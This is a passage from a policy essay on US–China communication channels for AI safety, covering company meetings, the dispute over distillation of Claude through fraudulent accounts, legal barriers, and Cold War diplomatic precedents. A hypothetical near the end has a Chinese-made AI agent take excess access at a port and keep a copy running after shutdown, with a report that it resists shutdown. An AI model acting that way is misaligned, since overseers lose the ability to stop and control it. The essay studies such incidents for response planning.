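At the same meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global alert system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both chief executives were addressing governments, but companies could exchange the names of emergency contacts without waiting for a treaty.

### Who has met whom

The best-known company meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to meet people from Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions, led the talks. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, adds that the organisers briefed White House,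 British and Chinese officials beforehand. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. DailyAI reported that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

One participant told the Financial Times that international standards on AI safety would be impossible without agreement among "this group of actors", but the group did not include the big Chinese companies. The Chinese academics could explain their research and their government's thinking, but they could not say how a ByteDance model had failed or promise that Baidu would change a test. The meetings produced no public joint test or document.

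In September 2024 Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group announced that they were developing security standards for language models with Microsoft, Google and Meta through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva body. The standards deal with risks such as data leaks and tampering with models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. This kind of work suits rivals because it produces a public text and no company has to describe its own failures. It helps less in an emergency, since an engineer who once drafted a clause with a Chinese colleague still needs permission to call that colleague about an accident.

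In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that Google DeepMind has also joined discussions hosted by Concordia. The American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the dangers. Concordia can pass on what it hears from those companies but cannot make commitments for them.

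American frontier developers have met Chinese academics and a Chinese safety organisation, and some American technology companies have written standards with Chinese companies. A standing channel between safety engineers at an American frontier developer and those at a Chinese one would be new.

### The quarrel over copying

Distillation means training a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of an expensive "teacher" model so that the student gains much of the teacher's skill, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

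Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

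By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They used the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft. The same month, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and that the Chinese government probably knew.

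China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, and that some had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to hold the planned AI talks (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address the allegations against each company or the American account of how the companies hid their requests.

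The commerce ministry defended a technique that Anthropic itself calls legitimate, but the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of use. The American side has given far more detail on that complaint. But outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China.

The first difficulty for safety contact is that the six companies include several of China's leading developers. A channel that excluded them would repeat the weakness of the Geneva meetings. Z.ai, which is on the American list, also made the open model that helped Hugging Face.

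Safety testing can also look like distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic identifies distillers by large volumes of repetitive prompts focused on a few abilities, and a thorough test of whether a model helps with hacking might look much the same. Distillers have often abused accounts meant for education and security research, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on those accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Americans can download Chinese open models and test them without asking. A Chinese laboratory could fairly complain that exchanging test results on these terms would be one-sided.

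The dispute has also affected the choice of host. The Frontier Model Forum already has rules for confidential exchange between competitors, but Chinese companies are unlikely to confide in a body that helps American companies catch them. Their reluctance has little to do with a lack of personal contacts, since the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

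### Legal obstacles

American export law covers know-how as well as goods, so showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor in California can count as an export. In 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's AI models Mythos and Fable for 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. During that time, a joint test of Fable with Chinese engineers would have needed official permission, even in Anthropic's own office.

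The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled items without a licence. In 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The list does not forbid conversation, and export rules generally do not cover published information. A company can therefore reduce the risk of breaking export rules by publishing a test method before discussing it with Chinese colleagues.

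Competition law makes companies cautious even with their American rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter plainly beneficial cooperation on safety. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and that getting an opinion from the authorities often takes months. Officials withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. Meserole testified that the forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models.

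American researchers asked Concordia whether both countries might slow down together, a question that is among the riskiest legally. Courts can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back products as illegal without weighing its benefits. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address certain AI dangers. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. Writing in Just Security, people who helped develop the proposal present it as a way for American companies to work together, partly against Chinese copying. An American company that wanted to coordinate with a Chinese one would still need separate legal advice.

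A useful account of how a safeguard failed may expose trade secrets by revealing how the safeguard works. Members of the Frontier Model Forum address this risk through a 2025 agreement that limits their use of shared information to purposes such as testing models, improving safeguards and responding to incidents. American and Chinese companies would have little chance of enforcing such an agreement against each other, so each should share only what it could tolerate the other misusing.

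American companies also face political risks. Maxwell reports that two Republican lawmakers are investigating how American companies use Chinese AI models. A company that opened a safety channel with a Chinese developer could expect similar questions and would want written support from its own government first.

### CAISI and CnAISDA as counterparts

CAISI, the American testing body, has voluntary agreements to evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the US government's largest reservoir of expertise in this work. Its position is also unsettled. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations while they carried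 out an executive order on frontier models. Under that order, security agencies and CAISI are developing a classified test of models' hacking ability, which they could hardly discuss with Chinese colleagues.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the main job of CnAISDA, the Chinese network, was to represent China abroad. The network was less than five months old at the time. It did not test models itself, but three of its members did: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They checked, among other things, whether models could help users make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. The network's exact relationship with the government was also unclear, although its leaders credibly claimed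 official support.

If CAISI dealt only with CnAISDA's leaders, it would get more diplomacy than technical exchange and add little redundancy. The network's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its prominent figures include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who already take part in the unofficial dialogues. CAISI would learn more from the members that run tests. Among these, the Shanghai AI Laboratory would add a partner outside Tsinghua. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, added the Beijing academy to its Entity List in 2025 but not the Shanghai laboratory, so a meeting with the academy would be awkward even if it were legal.

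### What they could exchange at low risk

The table sorts possible exchanges roughly from the safest to the most delicate. The assessments are judgements.

| Exchange | Example | What a rival could learn | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | What counts as a model copying itself | Almost nothing | Keep to terms that testers use |
| Incident formats | A blank form for the system, time, servers and blocking instructions | Almost nothing | Treat completed forms as sensitive |
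| Evaluation methods | How to set up a test for deception and how often to repeat it | How to test better | Withhold questions about weapons and hacking |
| Results on one open model | Both sides run their own tests and compare scores | How skilled the other side's testers are | Use a model from a third country |
| Safeguard methods | How a filter recognises dangerous requests | Clues for getting around the filter | Leave until other exchanges have worked |

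Testing the same open model and comparing results would probably teach both sides the most for the least risk. Suppose the American testers find that the model deceives its users in 4% of trials and the Chinese testers find 20%. They can then check whether the difference comes from their prompts, number of trials or definitions of deception, without revealing anything about a company's proprietary model. Using a model from a third country would keep the exercise from becoming a ranking of American and Chinese products.

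The Asia Society briefing suggests that misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons may be the most manageable early subject, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread. A similar group of topics ranked near the top for combined feasibility and value in Kimmel's small survey. But a good test question about a pathogen can itself be dangerous. American practice on nuclear risks offers a partial solution. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have evaluated Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024. The laboratories and Anthropic also developed filters for dangerous requests and are sharing the method, but not the secret tests, with other American developers.

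### Two precedents from nuclear science

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration argued that nobody could reliably verify a ban on nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union might hide small explosions. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers, which record ground tremors, near both countries' test sites. By July, American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet site.

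Both governments kept control of the project. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 after an 18-month pause, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its tests. The United States put conditions on the Soviet scientists' visas. The project still collected data on how well the local rock carried tremors, which matters for detecting small explosions, and it showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments near a test site. In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The private project probably made that easier to accept, but Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's interest in arms control may have mattered more, and the project depended on his approval.

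In the mid-1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began an exchange with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify arms control and how to protect nuclear material with sensors, seals and accounting systems. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a joint system in Beijing. The Chinese academy had been on the US Entity List since 1997, so the list did not rule out technical work that Washington wanted.

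In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about American warheads. The exchange ended amid the uproar, although the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month would have strained it anyway. The best-known suspected theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, happened before the exchange began. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges. Careful conduct within the exchange therefore could not protect it from a scandal that began outside it.

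The seismic project was easier to defend because an environmental group had no warhead designs to lose and a seismometer only records ground motion. An AI developer is more like a weapons laboratory, since its engineers work close to secrets that a rival wants. This is a reason to leave routine exchange to testing organisations that have no access to the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to bring in developers when there is an incident or when the testers need an explanation. This division would slow some discussions but make a charge of spying less plausible.

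### What a company-level channel would need

Chinese developers would have to take part, including some of the six that Washington has accused in the distillation dispute. The safety staff who attend should have no role in that dispute, and taking part should not give anyone access to another company's closed models. Governments and company lawyers could continue the dispute elsewhere.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends keeping information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate, which would also suit rivals well. Testers could share methods throughout the year. Developers would report incidents to their own governments, which would decide what to send through the official line. During an incident, engineers would talk to each other only about stopping the system. The forum warns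 that companies share less if joining a discussion exposes them to reporting duties. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so an American engineer who tells a Chinese company about such a flaw should assume that the Chinese government will learn of it.

Companies need to get legal permission for these exchanges before the first emergency. The Commerce Department could list the forms, terms and test methods that companies may discuss without a licence, and the Justice Department could say which exchanges it would not challenge under competition law. Kimmel suggests that the US government invite public comments on which safety efforts would suffer without the other country's government involvement, and on which practices industry supports. Companies could use their comments to ask for this permission.

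The channel also needs a host that both sides can accept. The Shaikh Group has convened such a meeting with the governments' knowledge, and Concordia has recently had access to American laboratories. Using both would protect the channel if either lost its funding or its visas.

For emergencies, each developer could name an engineer and a deputy who can answer at any hour, and authorise them in advance to discuss its systems. The companies should test the line every month. This is worth setting up first, because exchanging names and telephone numbers reveals no technology and would help in an accident even if the companies had agreed on nothing else.

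## Keeping messages consistent and showing who speaks with authority

When engineers, scientists and officials can all contact their counterparts, they may contradict one another. The receiver can also misjudge a message's authority, mistaking a private idea for a government's offer or the reverse.

A receiver has to work out who sent a message, whom the sender speaks for and why the sender is speaking now. Suppose a Chinese professor tells an American colleague that Beijing would accept joint tests of a certain kind of model. The same words could be an offer from a ministry, an attempt by the professor to attract American interest that would help her persuade the ministry, or the ministry's way of finding out how eager the Americans are.

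A government likes a deniable route because it can easily disown the message, but that also makes the message weak evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Americans think there is a 50% chance that Beijing would accept the tests. If it would, there is a 60% chance that the professor says so, and if it would not, there is still a 40% chance that she floats the idea herself. Hearing her should raise the American estimate only to 60%. If the ministry would send a signed note 60% of the time when it meant it, but perhaps 2% of the time when it did not, because withdrawing the note would damage its credibility, then a note should raise the estimate from 50% to about 97%.

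### The journalist and the KGB officer

On 26 October 1962, when an American attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba seemed near, John Scali of ABC News had lunch with a counsellor from the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the counsellor was really Alexander Feklisov, the KGB's station chief. Scali then told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took this for the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership.

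Late that afternoon, a private letter arrived from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. It was vaguer than Feklisov's terms, and President Kennedy's advisers read those terms as filling in its details. That evening Scali told Feklisov, on the highest authority, that Washington saw real possibilities in the proposal.

Fursenko and Naftali found in *Using KGB Documents* that Moscow had almost certainly made no such proposal. Feklisov reported in his cable that Scali was the frightened one and had wondered aloud why Castro could not offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack. Each man had reported the other as the source of the idea. The KGB did not know that its officer was in touch with the White House, and Feklisov had to explain in the cable who Scali was. He sent it at about midnight. It reached Moscow at 2:20 the next afternoon, took an hour to decipher and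 summarise, and then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev had sent Kennedy a second letter, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

On the same day, Kennedy mistakenly believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev personally, and the KGB handled a genuine White House message as routine intelligence. Feklisov had repeatedly asked Scali to confirm that he spoke for the White House.

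The Americans also had less confirmation than they thought. The letter and the lunch seemed to support each other, but the UN secretary-general had been suggesting a similar formula since 24 October, and Feklisov mentioned that Cuba's UN delegate had also suggested one. When an idea is already circulating, two people can repeat it without either having a government's approval.

The mistake did little harm because the terms were close to what both leaders could accept, but it might have done more if the two men had gone further. At the evening meeting, Feklisov added that UN observers should watch American forces leave the southern United States, and Scali would not discuss it. Yet according to the summary of a Soviet report published by the History and Public Policy Program (1962), Washington might secretly pledge to withdraw those troops.

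The next evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the account reprinted by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 and met him at the Department of Justice half an hour later. Dobrynin reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) that they spoke alone and that the American military was pressing the president to return fire. Besides the pledge not to invade, Robert Kennedy offered a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey.

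This offer was also deniable. Khrushchev tried to confirm it in a private letter, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. Raymond Garthoff, introducing Soviet records published alongside Fursenko and Naftali's article, adds that Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a draft written agreement on 29 October and was sharply rebuffed the next day. The two governments kept the bargain secret from the public, but neither man had to guess whom the other represented.

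The dispute over the lunch continues. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council describes official diplomatic channels at the time as "nonexistent", although Dobrynin met Robert Kennedy three times that week.

### Two sets of negotiators in the SALT talks

Professionals can create the same confusion as amateur diplomats like Scali and Feklisov. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet one. On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, privately proposed a deal to Dobrynin that combined limits on missile defences with a freeze on new land-based missiles. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, describes how Nixon and Kissinger hid this back channel from Smith and from the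 secretaries of state and defence.

At a dinner on 4 May, Semenov read Smith some ideas from a written brief, and the following Sunday he expanded on them for five hours on a boat. Smith had never heard of the terms, so he reported them as a new Soviet proposal. Kissinger recognised them as his own offer, which Moscow had not yet answered.

The telephone call that followed appears in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the US State Department's published records. Kissinger told Dobrynin that "our channel is not working properly" and that Moscow was either confused or deliberately bypassing the president. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and asked, "Was it an official proposal or a guess of Smith?" Kissinger could not tell his colleagues to disregard Semenov, because they did not know about his talks with Dobrynin.

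Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that the Soviet negotiators knew about the back channel and used it to seek better terms. But Dobrynin told Kissinger that the negotiators knew nothing about it. The written brief suggests that Semenov had some kind of instructions, but it doesn't show that he knew where the ideas came from.

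Kissinger told Smith about the deal on 19 May 1971, a day before Nixon announced it. Kissinger partly relied on Dobrynin's word for one important condition, that the two sides would conclude the offensive and defensive agreements together. He had wanted the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet letter. Dobrynin replied that the letter already implied it and that asking the Politburo again would cause delay, so Kissinger settled for writing down the American understanding.

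The errors continued in 1972. In January, Kissinger told Smith in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Dobrynin seemed to prefer limiting submarine-launched missiles over limiting the submarines themselves. On 29 January he corrected this, saying that Dobrynin had seemed to prefer the opposite. Smith had the ambassador's views only from Kissinger, so he could not catch the mistake.

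In March, Secretary of State William Rogers told Soviet ambassador Dobrynin that the United States wanted the agreement to cover submarine missiles. When Dobrynin asked what he meant, Rogers said he did not know the details, which Dobrynin had already learned from Kissinger. Documents described by the National Security Archive show that Kissinger also told Dobrynin what he should and should not tell Rogers.

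On 25 May, while Nixon was in Moscow to conclude the deal, Kissinger telephoned Helsinki for urgent advice about missiles on old Soviet diesel submarines. Smith replied in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation* (1972) that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to advise with confidence. He suggested a compromise, but after rereading his message he wired a harder position, which brought an angry answer.

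Smith later told the broadcaster WGBH that after the summit he asked the White House for a paper stating exactly what it had agreed to. It took five drafts to produce one that made sense. He also thought Kissinger had thrown away leverage by telling Dobrynin that Washington would accept a deal with or without submarine missiles. The Soviet Union ended up with a ceiling of 62 submarines and 950 launchers, well above the American one. Smith saw little military harm in the difference but thought it looked bad.

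In *Nixon's Back Channel to Moscow*, Moss judges back channels necessary and effective, but finds that they worked best as a supplement to normal diplomacy. A History News Network review of the book credits Nixon's channel with a large part in peacefully settling the 1970 dispute over the submarine base the Soviet Union was building at Cienfuegos, Cuba. SALT also produced two agreements.

It is harder to say whether the deal needed a secret channel. Smith told WGBH that the same deal had been available in October 1970, but his date is doubtful because the Soviet side formally proposed a treaty on missile defences alone that December. Garthoff, who served on the delegation, was more cautious in an interview published by the National Security Archive. He said the channel did find a new basis for agreement, but the delegations could probably have reached a similar one if they had been given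 the same authority. Most of the known errors came from hiding one channel from the people working in the other, which a government can avoid even if it wants two channels.

### Rules for messages and what they cost

Each channel should have a defined job that both sides know. For AI, duty officers could send warnings over the incident channel, engineers could discuss how to stop a system, and scientists could compare test methods. In SALT, by contrast, two pairs of people were negotiating the same terms. A shared description of their job would also have helped the mismatched delegations that met in Geneva in 2024. But people who stick to narrow jobs cannot easily stand in for one another. The two governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on exceptions. For example, they could let engineers pass on an official warning word for word if nobody answers the incident channel within an hour.

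Senders should also mark each message with its level of authority. Four labels would probably be enough.

| Label | Who uses it | What the receiver can assume |
|---|---|---|
| **Official position** | Named officials | The government stands by it until it sends a correction |
| **Authorised exploration** | Someone the government has asked to test an idea | The government is interested but has promised nothing |
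| **Technical report** | Engineers and testers | Their organisation believed these facts at the stated time |
| **Personal view** | Anyone | Nobody else has agreed to it |

Diplomats already do this informally. In January 1972 Dobrynin told Kissinger that he was "thinking out loud", and Kissinger passed the phrase on to Smith. Labels have limits, though. That same month Kissinger sent Smith a warning from Nixon that "non-committal explorations get to be committal very quickly". Labels also reduce the deniability that makes unofficial contact attractive. A scientist who once carries an authorised exploration may look like a government messenger at every later meeting, so governments should choose someone else to carry such messages where they can. A sender can also lie about the label, which requires other defences.

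On each side, one office should keep track of all contacts, so that it notices a contradiction before the other side does. The record can be a short list of who spoke to whom, when, under which label and about what. Fuller notes can take a long time to write. Smith's interpreters sometimes needed eight hours to write up a single conversation with the Soviet delegation.

The Nixon administration had, in effect, such an office, since Kissinger knew about both channels. It failed because that knowledge stayed within his office. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT records calls his exchanges with Smith "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding". The people who carry messages need to see the parts of the record relevant to their work, or nobody can correct the office when it is wrong.

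This rule threatens the channels' independence more than any other. If every contact needs the office's approval, a hostile minister or an overworked clerk can close all the channels at once. Suppose two channels each fail in 30% of crises. If requiring approval raised the chance that one cause would cut both from 5% to 15%, it would remove about a third of the protection that the second channel gives. The office should therefore clear official positions in advance and be told about everything else afterwards, say within a day, and people should continue their contacts if it does not reply. A register would change little in China, where leaders can already stop most contact. In the United States, it could weaken the variety of channels that let a private committee continue its exchanges in 1989 after the National Academy of Sciences had stopped.

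A receiver should confirm important messages through a second channel and check that the two sources are independent. The American estimate should rise from 60% to 69% if a second professor independently repeats the first one's remark about joint tests, but stay at 60% if both heard it at the same dinner. In 1962 Rusk could have asked Dobrynin whether Feklisov's terms came from Moscow. Dobrynin was unsure which man had proposed them, and learning that would have been a useful warning to Rusk.

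Confirmation takes time, and it can expose a professor if her frank remark comes back to her ministry as an official question. If a government refuses to act until two channels agree, losing either one will stop it from acting. Two independent channels that each work in 70% of crises will both work in only 49%. It is therefore best to require confirmation only for offers, accusations and anything that might lead to retaliation. A port operator warned to block a network address can usually block it first and check afterwards.

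The last rule is to brief unofficial participants without instructing them. They need to know their government's public position and which subjects are under negotiation so that they can tell when they are contradicting it, but they should remain free to do so openly. The lack of a briefing embarrassed even Smith, who was an official. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* recounts that in October 1971 he learned from a news ticker that Nixon might discuss SALT in Moscow, and complained to Kissinger, "I look like a fool with Semenov".

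Even a light briefing makes an expert look less independent, and the other side may assume she is repeating orders. It also gives her information that someone may try to extract. Officials should leave negotiating limits out of the briefing and let anyone decline it. A participant who declines may say something awkward, but the other side will have more reason to believe that her opinion is her own.

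### Three accounts of one failure

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent, which plans cargo for shipping lines, begins changing crane instructions at a California port. Within two hours, Americans receive three honest messages.

| Sender | Receiver | Message | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer | The port's software supplier | A wrong setting gave the agent too much access, and we have cancelled its passwords | The company's logs up to nine o'clock; two servers at the port not yet checked |
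| Scientist in Shanghai | An American professor | I have heard that this agent resists being shut down | A colleague's test of an earlier version |
| Ministry official | The American duty officer | The incident is over | A summary of the engineer's report |

Without rules, American officials might mistake the engineer and the ministry for two sources that confirm each other, and send the port's staff home. Or they might believe the scientist and wrongly conclude that Beijing is covering up a dangerous system.

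With the rules in place, the engineer marks his message as a technical report and gives the time of his last log entry. The scientist marks hers as a personal view and adds that it is second-hand. The official marks the ministry's message as an official position and names the company's report as its source. The American office that tracks contacts sees that the ministry and the engineer are one source, and that neither has mentioned the port's own servers.

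The port blocks the agent's network addresses immediately, since this does little harm even if the warning is mistaken. The duty officer asks the ministry over the incident channel whether any copy could still be running at the port. The ministry puts the engineer on the call, and he explains that he hasn't checked two servers. The ministry then corrects its position from "over" to "passwords cancelled, two servers unchecked". Meanwhile the professor asks the scientist which version her colleague tested, and learns that it was an older one. The port's staff search the two servers, find a copy of the agent still running and stop it. The port's own logs give the Americans evidence that doesn't depend on anyone in China.

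The scientist was wrong about the version, but her message gave the Americans a reason to keep looking. If Beijing had required clearance for every message, she would probably have stayed silent. The Americans would then have received one consistent account, that the incident was over, while the agent was still running.

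## Guarding against espionage and influence operations

Labels and cross-checks help honest people avoid confusion, but they offer less protection against someone who joins unofficial exchanges to collect secrets, or who promotes a government's views while posing as independent. Honest experts can also do harm by revealing more than they meant to.

### How the three dangers work

People who recruit secret sources usually work in small steps. An intelligence officer, or a go-between who may look like a fellow academic, finds an expert with useful knowledge and offers a fee for a lecture or a short report on a harmless subject. Later, the recruiter asks for material that is not public. By the time the expert guesses who the client is, he has taken the money and may be afraid to tell anyone.

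Influence operations work through people whom the other side already respects. A government can choose which experts attend, tell them what to argue, and use invitations, access or funding to reward foreigners who agree. Honest dialogue is also meant to persuade, but influence operations differ mainly in what participants conceal. For example, a Chinese professor might argue that Washington uses AI safety as a pretext for export controls. Her audience can weigh the argument, but if she hides that a ministry wrote it, they may count her as independent support for the official view.

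People can leak secrets by accident. Suppose an engineer from an American company mentions that safety tests on a new model used 200 chips for 30 days. The next day, a colleague says that testing took about 5% as much computing as training. Someone who hears both remarks can work out that training took about 120,000 chip-days, which the company may have wanted to keep private. Security agencies have the same worry about government information. The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin that five allied countries issued in June 2026, warns that a rival can combine unclassified details with more sensitive reports to form a full picture.

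Court files and archives document many cases of recruitment and some influence operations. Accidental leaks rarely leave a record because they may go unnoticed, so any estimate of the danger they pose is guesswork.

### Soviet control of the Pugwash delegates

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, and the organisers wanted everyone to attend as an individual. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) uses the Soviet group's own records to show how far its delegates were from that ideal.

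The Communist Party leadership approved all four members of the first Soviet delegation. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and aide but also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions. They were to use the new Soviet satellites to show how urgent disarmament had become, and to blame radiation dangers on weapons, not nuclear power. At the third conference, they were to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East.

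The party also used Pugwash at home. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, pointed to the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests. The party's Central Committee then ordered a large meeting in Moscow and extensive press coverage of the first Pugwash conference. More than 2,000 scientists and scholars attended the meeting in September, and the opening speaker said that they and their government held the same view of atomic weapons.

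Ideas also passed from American scientists to Soviet ones. At the 1958 conference the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested unofficial disarmament talks between ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet delegation, took the idea to Khrushchev. The party approved it that June, but the first talks weren't held until 1960. American scientists also worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues that both countries should limit missile defences, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

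The Soviet Communist Party chose the Soviet delegates to Pugwash and wrote their main arguments, but it did not run the conferences, and its own leaders heard American ideas through them. Some American critics called Pugwash a communist front and Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism, but neither label fits this evidence well. Lüscher describes surveillance and propaganda, but no case of stolen secrets.

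It is hard to tell how well the party's control worked. Soviet delegates had to convince their superiors that they had followed orders, so their reports may exaggerate their obedience. For example, the public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference called the atmosphere cordial, while the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the start. Little evidence survives of what people said in private.

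Andrei Sakharov took a harsher view, calling the Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" in a 1982 letter quoted in *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026). The Communist Party supervised even small matters. *CPSU and Peace Propaganda*, the Bukovsky Archive's list of party documents, records that the Soviet Pugwash Committee asked the party in April 1980 for permission to pay membership dues. It also lists a November 1979 decision, made for the Soviet Peace Committee, on transport for 400 foreign delegates.

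Claims that a particular scientist gave away secrets need stronger proof. In November 1945 a Soviet operative approached the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and the secret police's report to Stalin on the meeting appears in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4*. Almost fifty years later Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, claimed in his memoirs that Bohr had knowingly handed over sensitive atomic data. Historians and scientists were deeply sceptical, according to Zubok's *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet "Witnesses"*. The report proves that the Soviet Union tried to use Bohr, but it doesn't prove that he agreed.

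### Chinese approaches to academics and think-tank staff

Dickson Yeo was a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore when he went to Beijing to give a presentation on politics. Chinese intelligence operatives recruited him after the trip, according to The Standard's *Singaporean Yeo Jun Wei dug up US info for Chinese agents*. In July 2020 he pleaded guilty in Washington to acting as an illegal foreign agent. He admitted working for Chinese intelligence between 2015 and 2019.

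The US Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty* describes Yeo's methods. He paid Americans to write reports that he said were for clients in Asia. In 2018 he advertised jobs under the name of a prominent American consulting firm, and 90% of the CVs he received came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. His handlers taught him to look for weaknesses, such as money problems or unhappiness at work. He was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

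An academic invitation also played a part in the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom an American court sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022. An engineer at GE Aviation had accepted a paid invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing, where he met Xu, who was using a false name.

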